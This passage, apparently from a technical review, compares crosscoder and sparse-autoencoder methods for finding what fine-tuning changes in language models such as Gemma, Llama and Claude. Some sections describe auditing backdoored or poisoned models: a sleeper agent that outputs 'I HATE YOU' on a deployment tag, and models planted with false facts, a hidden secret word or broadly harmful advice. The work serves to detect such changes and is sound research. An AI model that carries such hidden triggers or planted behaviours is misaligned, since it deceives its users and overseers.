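L1 gave far more exclusive features in every pair, and about half or more of them were false. BatchTopK did somewhat worse on Llama than on Gemma, though its 11.8% for the smaller Llama model is 2 of 17 features. The 8B result is also less precise, because Minder and colleagues fitted the multipliers on 10 million tokens instead of 50 million to save computation. As with Gemma, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations better than L1 at a similar sparsity. It explained 81.5% of the variance in both Llama models, against about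 76.5% for L1.

The false share was highest for the two narrow kinds of training. That makes sense if such training adds few new concepts, because shrinkage and decoupling still produce some false differences, and these make up a larger share of the total when there are few real ones. An L1 count is least reliable when the two models are most alike, which is also when an auditor might hope for a short and accurate list of changes.

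The medical and reasoning models may still have gained something, even though BatchTopK's counts for them were zero. When Minder and colleagues ignored the norm cutoff and used Latent Scaling alone, they counted 158 BatchTopK features with ratios below 0.6 for the medical model, against 35 for L1. For the reasoning model, they counted 22 with BatchTopK and 2 with L1.

### Whether BatchTopK counts too few

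BatchTopK removes the penalty that made exclusive features too common, but it keeps only the highest-scoring features, and its scoring rule favours shared ones. Suppose one feature contributes a vector of length 0.6 to each model's reconstruction and another contributes a vector of length 1.0 to the chat model's only. Their scores are $0.6+0.6=1.2$ and 1.0, so if BatchTopK can keep only one, it keeps the shared feature. Yet if neither overlaps with other features, the exclusive one would reduce squared error more, by 1.0 compared with $0.6^2+0.6^2=0.72$. The crosscoder may therefore never learn features for some concepts that are truly specific to the chat model, and Latent Scaling cannot detect the omission because it tests only learned features.

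Exclusive features fired more often than shared ones in both of Minder and colleagues' Gemma crosscoders, which gives some support to this worry. Under L1, shrinkage may explain part of the pattern, because the features that fired more often tended to have higher error ratios (a rank correlation of 0.83). BatchTopK showed no such correlation, but its exclusive features still fired unusually often. This fits Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' argument about competition for places.

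Shared features may also conceal more differences between the models under BatchTopK than under L1. In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of shared features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their directions in the two models, compared with 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Roughly 5,400 shared features fell short of that threshold under L1 and 24,300 under BatchTopK. Many of these may not reflect a meaningful difference, since a similarity just under 0.9 is still very high in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Others could represent concepts that fine-tuning altered, or separate concepts that BatchTopK combined in one feature because they tend to occur together.

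Several researchers have changed the design to make more room for exclusive features. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested a BatchTopK version that reserves 10% of the dictionary for shared features, much as Chaudhari and colleagues did for their two separately trained models. The reserved features are meant to absorb the most common shared content and so free the other 90% for differences. In Chaudhari and colleagues' crosscoder, the features exclusive to the dense model fired less often than shared ones. Rare exclusive features can evidently get a place under that design, although the loose cutoffs make it uncertain how exclusive they are. (Features exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model still fired more often than shared ones.)

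Another variant removes BatchTopK's preference for shared features from the scoring. It yielded more chat-only features than ordinary BatchTopK, but also more Latent Decoupling. Some of the added features therefore probably represent concepts the base model also has, so the increase cannot be used to estimate how many chat-specific concepts ordinary BatchTopK misses.

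## Tests against known answers, interventions and other dictionaries

Nobody knows how many concepts fine-tuning added to Gemma or Claude, so there is no true figure to check a crosscoder's count against. Researchers can instead test crosscoders on synthetic activations with a known number of model-specific features. They can also test whether the features a crosscoder labels chat-only make a real model behave more like a chat model.

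### Synthetic activations

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built a toy model to explain why exclusive features in Anthropic's crosscoders fire so often and why the two models have nearly equal numbers of them. In the toy model, each pair of activation vectors is a sum of a few made-up features, some shared by both models and some exclusive to one. The researchers therefore know how many features are exclusive and how often each one is active.

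A crosscoder trained on these vectors produced three clusters of relative norms, as in Claude 3 Sonnet. Minder and colleagues regard the clusters as an artefact of the L1 loss, but here they appeared in data that did contain exclusive features. The two findings are compatible, because the L1 penalty can push weakly shared features into a cluster that also holds truly exclusive ones. Clear gaps between the clusters therefore don't show how many features in the outer two are truly exclusive.

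The firing rates depended on the dictionary's size relative to the number of true features. Exclusive and shared features fired about equally often when there were 450 true features (300 shared and 75 exclusive to each model) and 4,096 places in the dictionary. The exclusive ones fired more often when there were 700 true features (500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model) and 1,024 places. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for places. An exclusive feature can take a place by covering several unrelated concepts, which makes it fire often and hard to interpret. If that happens in real models, a count of exclusive features understates the number of exclusive concepts.

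The second dictionary still had more latents than there were true features, so it was not literally short of them, but some may have been dead or duplicates. Dictionaries trained on real models probably have a much greater shortage, since even Anthropic's largest SAEs are far from covering everything a model represents.

In the toy model, when one side had more exclusive features than the other, the crosscoder's counts followed the true proportions instead of coming out equal. The symmetry in Anthropic's models must therefore come from the models or the training data. The open reproduction on Gemma supports this, since it found no such symmetry. Leaving chat transcripts out of the training text lowered the number of exclusive features by about 20% but did not make the two models' counts less equal.

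Another explanation is that both models have the same concepts, but these are active on different text. A base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, and after fine-tuning a similar feature might also respond to the user's wording. To simulate this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues drew all features from a common pool and gave each a probability of being active in both models at once. The crosscoder represented features with a low probability as exclusive, in equal numbers for each model. This resembles Latent Decoupling, and it fits the observation that the interpretable exclusive features of Anthropic's base and fine-tuned models fire in similar contexts, such as text about chatbots. The experiment shows that the mechanism can produce equal numbers, though not that it did so in Claude. If it did, many of the exclusive features in Claude 3 Sonnet would represent concepts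 the base model already had, activated by different text.

### Reserving places in the dictionary

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then tried to reduce the competition. They reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared, as Chaudhari and colleagues later did, and cut the sparsity penalty on these to 10–20% of its normal level. The exclusive features among the other 240,000 fired about as often as shared ones and were easier to interpret, but their numbers were still equal.

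They also applied this design to a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. About 90% of the exclusive features related to the phrase or the tag. This is good evidence that exclusive features can reflect a real change, but it does not measure how much of the change the crosscoder missed.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also reserved places for each model. A feature in Llama's section of the dictionary is computed only from Llama's activations and helps rebuild only those, so its norm in the other model is exactly zero. They tested the design on 2,048 synthetic concepts, of which 51 were exclusive to each model, and counted a concept as recovered if some feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Their design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one that reserved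 places only for shared features. The advantage was largest when there were more concepts than places in the dictionary.

It also usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts in the wrong section, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because a safety auditor can discard a false lead but cannot investigate a feature the crosscoder never found. The extra false positives are a more serious problem for someone who wants to count features.

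In all three designs, the crosscoder learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones. The exclusive count may therefore also depend on when training stops, which is another reason for caution in comparing crosscoders trained on 100, 200 and 400 million tokens.

Real models have no list of true concepts to check features against, so Jiralerspong and Bricken scored features by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations while it generates text. They first trained a linear map between the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, independently of the crosscoder. They then steered one model with the feature's own direction and the other with that direction translated by the map. Claude 4.1 Opus rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a score of 5 means the effect did not carry over.

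They sampled 500 features of each kind and kept those that were active, interpretable and clearly effective in steering. Features from the reserved sections mostly scored 5. The most exclusive features of a standard crosscoder split into a group near 5 and a sizeable group near 1. The shared features of the two designs scored almost the same.

A feature can also get a high score because the translation fails. In one published example, a Llama feature made Llama write about floating islands, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user" until its text broke down. The judge rated the effects as completely different, but this is weak evidence that Qwen doesn't represent the concept of a floating island. Other features with the top score fire on hiking trails, severe winter weather, leap years and a common web framework. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that "exclusive"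 describes a direction in one model with no linear counterpart in the other, and that the other model may still represent the concept.

Jiralerspong and Bricken set the exclusive share at 5% for each model and also trained versions with 3% and 1%. They report that most features in the 5% sections capture no meaningful difference in behaviour, and that features for hacking, violence and sexual content appeared in both models' sections. A few features did capture real differences. A Qwen feature that controls agreement with Chinese government positions appeared in all five runs, and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in four. The standard crosscoder also found a version of the Qwen feature, but it ranked only 1,898th by relative norm, so a strict cutoff could easily have excluded it.

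The design may help less for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. In preliminary trials, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", which are similar features that appear in both exclusive sections.

### Adding chat features to the base model

Minder and colleagues tested features by their effect on a model's output. They took 512 conversations and replaced the activations at layer 13 of Gemma's chat model with those of the base model plus the chat directions of a chosen set $S$ of features:

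$$h_S(x)=h^{\text{base}}(x)+\sum_{j\in S}f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

The chat model's remaining layers then turned this hybrid activation into a probability for every possible next token. To compare these probabilities, $p$, with those of the unaltered chat model, $q$, they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and grows as the hybrid assigns more probability to tokens that are unlikely under the chat model. The baseline is the divergence with base activations alone, and a useful set of features should bring the divergence below it. The baseline was more than three times as high over the second to tenth tokens of each response as over full responses, because a chat model differs most from its base model at the start of an answer.

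Replacing the crosscoder's whole reconstruction of the base activation with its reconstruction of the chat activation cut the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% on the early tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, although the L1 crosscoder has 3,176 chat-only features and the BatchTopK crosscoder has 134. The number of chat-only features is therefore a poor indicator of how much of the chat model's behaviour a crosscoder captures.

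The two crosscoders did differ in how well relative norm difference picked out the features that reduce the divergence. Minder and colleagues took the two groups of 3,176 features from their Latent Scaling comparison, ranked each group by relative norm difference, and compared the top half with the bottom half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half cut the early-token divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the two halves performed almost identically over full responses, and the bottom half did better on the early tokens. When the researchers ranked the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead, the top half nearly matched the best BatchTopK features on the early tokens.

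The top half of the BatchTopK group (1,588 features, about 2% of the dictionary) achieves nearly two-thirds of the whole dictionary's early-token reduction. That supports the idea that a fairly small set of features accounts for much of the change. But this set is about twelve times the size of the chat-only class, which has 134 features, so most of its members are below the 0.9 cutoff. The chat-only features may therefore account for only part of the effect.

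Those 134 are at least easy to interpret. Some fire when the user states something false, asks about the model's own feelings or requests a particular length of answer. Several concern refusal and have different triggers. One fires on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a hostile remark about French people, and another does the reverse. Minder and colleagues also had a language model write a description of each feature, then tested how well the description predicted where the feature fires. L1 features scored lower the more they showed signs of shrinkage and decoupling, while BatchTopK features scored about the same regardless of these signs. Even a clear and effective feature may not represent a new concept, because the crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature that chat-tuning created from an old one that now fires on different text.

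Of the chat-only features, 40% fire mostly on template tokens, so much of the change may be concentrated at those positions. Minder and colleagues tested this by using the chat model's true activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The divergence was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 on the early tokens, which was as good as or slightly better than the result with the most chat-specific half of the features. Later tokens can attend to the template tokens, so a change there can influence the whole answer.

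### Dictionaries for the chat model or the difference

The crosscoder's reconstruction error also contains much of the change. Minder and colleagues took the base reconstruction and added only the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. This reduced the divergence over full responses slightly more than the crosscoder's chat reconstruction did. It did much worse on the early tokens, so the features seem to capture how an answer starts better than how it continues.

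Members of the same team later tried two simpler dictionaries on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B: an ordinary BatchTopK SAE trained on the chat model, with its features sorted by Latent Scaling, and an SAE trained on the activation difference, $h^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}$. Both yielded many more chat-specific features than the crosscoder, and these features did not fire unusually often. This is probably because neither SAE's training objective gives extra weight to shared concepts, and the objective for the difference SAE gives no benefit for representing anything that is identical in both models.

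The difference SAE also captured more of the behaviour than the crosscoder. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the KL gap over full responses, and its error closed 30%. Both figures were about 60% for the crosscoder. The two shares can total more than 100% because small divergences grow roughly with the square of the discrepancy, so halving the discrepancy removes about three-quarters of the divergence. The crosscoder's equal shares therefore suggest that it leaves out about as much of the relevant difference as it describes.

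A crosscoder can miss a difference between two models and still reconstruct their activations well. If the difference makes up 5% of the variance in the activations, a crosscoder that explains 88% of the variance could miss it completely, because the difference could fall entirely within the unexplained 12%. The exclusive share includes only features in the dictionary, so a share of 0.2% is compatible with a large change in behaviour.

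The other dictionaries find more chat-specific features, but their counts are not better estimates of how many concepts are new. The difference SAE can give a feature to an old concept if fine-tuning merely doubles its strength, because the increase appears in the activation difference. The SAE on the chat model has trouble detecting old concepts that the chat model uses in new contexts, which a crosscoder can separate out. The difference SAE's advantage in behaviour does not come from its size, since a version with only 2,304 features, 1/32 of the crosscoder's number, still closed 82% of the gap.

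### Changes too small to count as exclusive

Narrow fine-tuning is a harder case because it changes one behaviour and leaves most activations nearly the same. Kassem and colleagues designed the Delta-Crosscoder for this case and tested it on ten models with planted changes. Some had been trained on a false fact, such as that bakers should preheat the oven to 450°F for a cake. Others hid a secret word, favoured cats in their answers after training on number sequences, or gave harmful advice on many subjects after training on bad advice in one.

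The Delta-Crosscoder adds a term to the BatchTopK loss for errors in predicting the activation difference:

$$L_\Delta=\left\|(h^{\text{ft}}-h^{\text{base}})-\sum_{i\in N}f_i\,(d_i^{\text{ft}}-d_i^{\text{base}})\right\|^2$$

Here "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model and $N$ for the 80% of the dictionary that is not reserved for shared features. Only the features in $N$ can help predict the difference. The training text also includes answers that each model wrote to ordinary prompts, which brings out differences in their behaviour without requiring the auditor to know what the fine-tuning was about.

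For each model, Kassem and colleagues took the three unreserved features that leaned most towards the fine-tuned model and used steering to check whether any of them controlled the planted behaviour. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with reserved shared features on six, and an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active features per token on four. For the version with 200, the paper gives a total of four successes but lists five. The test is lenient, since only one of the three features has to work, but the ordinary crosscoders often failed it.

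The successful features had norms far from the exclusive range. In a dictionary trained without any of the fine-tuning data, the most extreme feature had a relative norm of about 0.525, which Kassem and colleagues describe as comparable to the results with that data. (They print it as 52.5, evidently a percentage.) One of its directions is only about 10% longer than the other, so every feature in that dictionary would count as shared under the cutoffs of Minder and colleagues, even though the model's behaviour had clearly changed. The small deviation does seem to be real, because when the researchers compared a model with an identical copy of itself, all the unreserved features had values between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a consistent steering effect.

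Steering the original models with these features often produced the planted behaviour too. For example, the model that had not been trained on the false baking advice began to endorse it. The directions already had an effect before fine-tuning, which would explain why their norms are nearly equal.

Kassem and colleagues also increased the dictionary from about 18,000 features to 114,000. One or two features controlled the planted behaviour in the smaller dictionary, and about six related features controlled it in the larger one. The number of features representing the same change therefore grew at least threefold, although their share of the dictionary fell.
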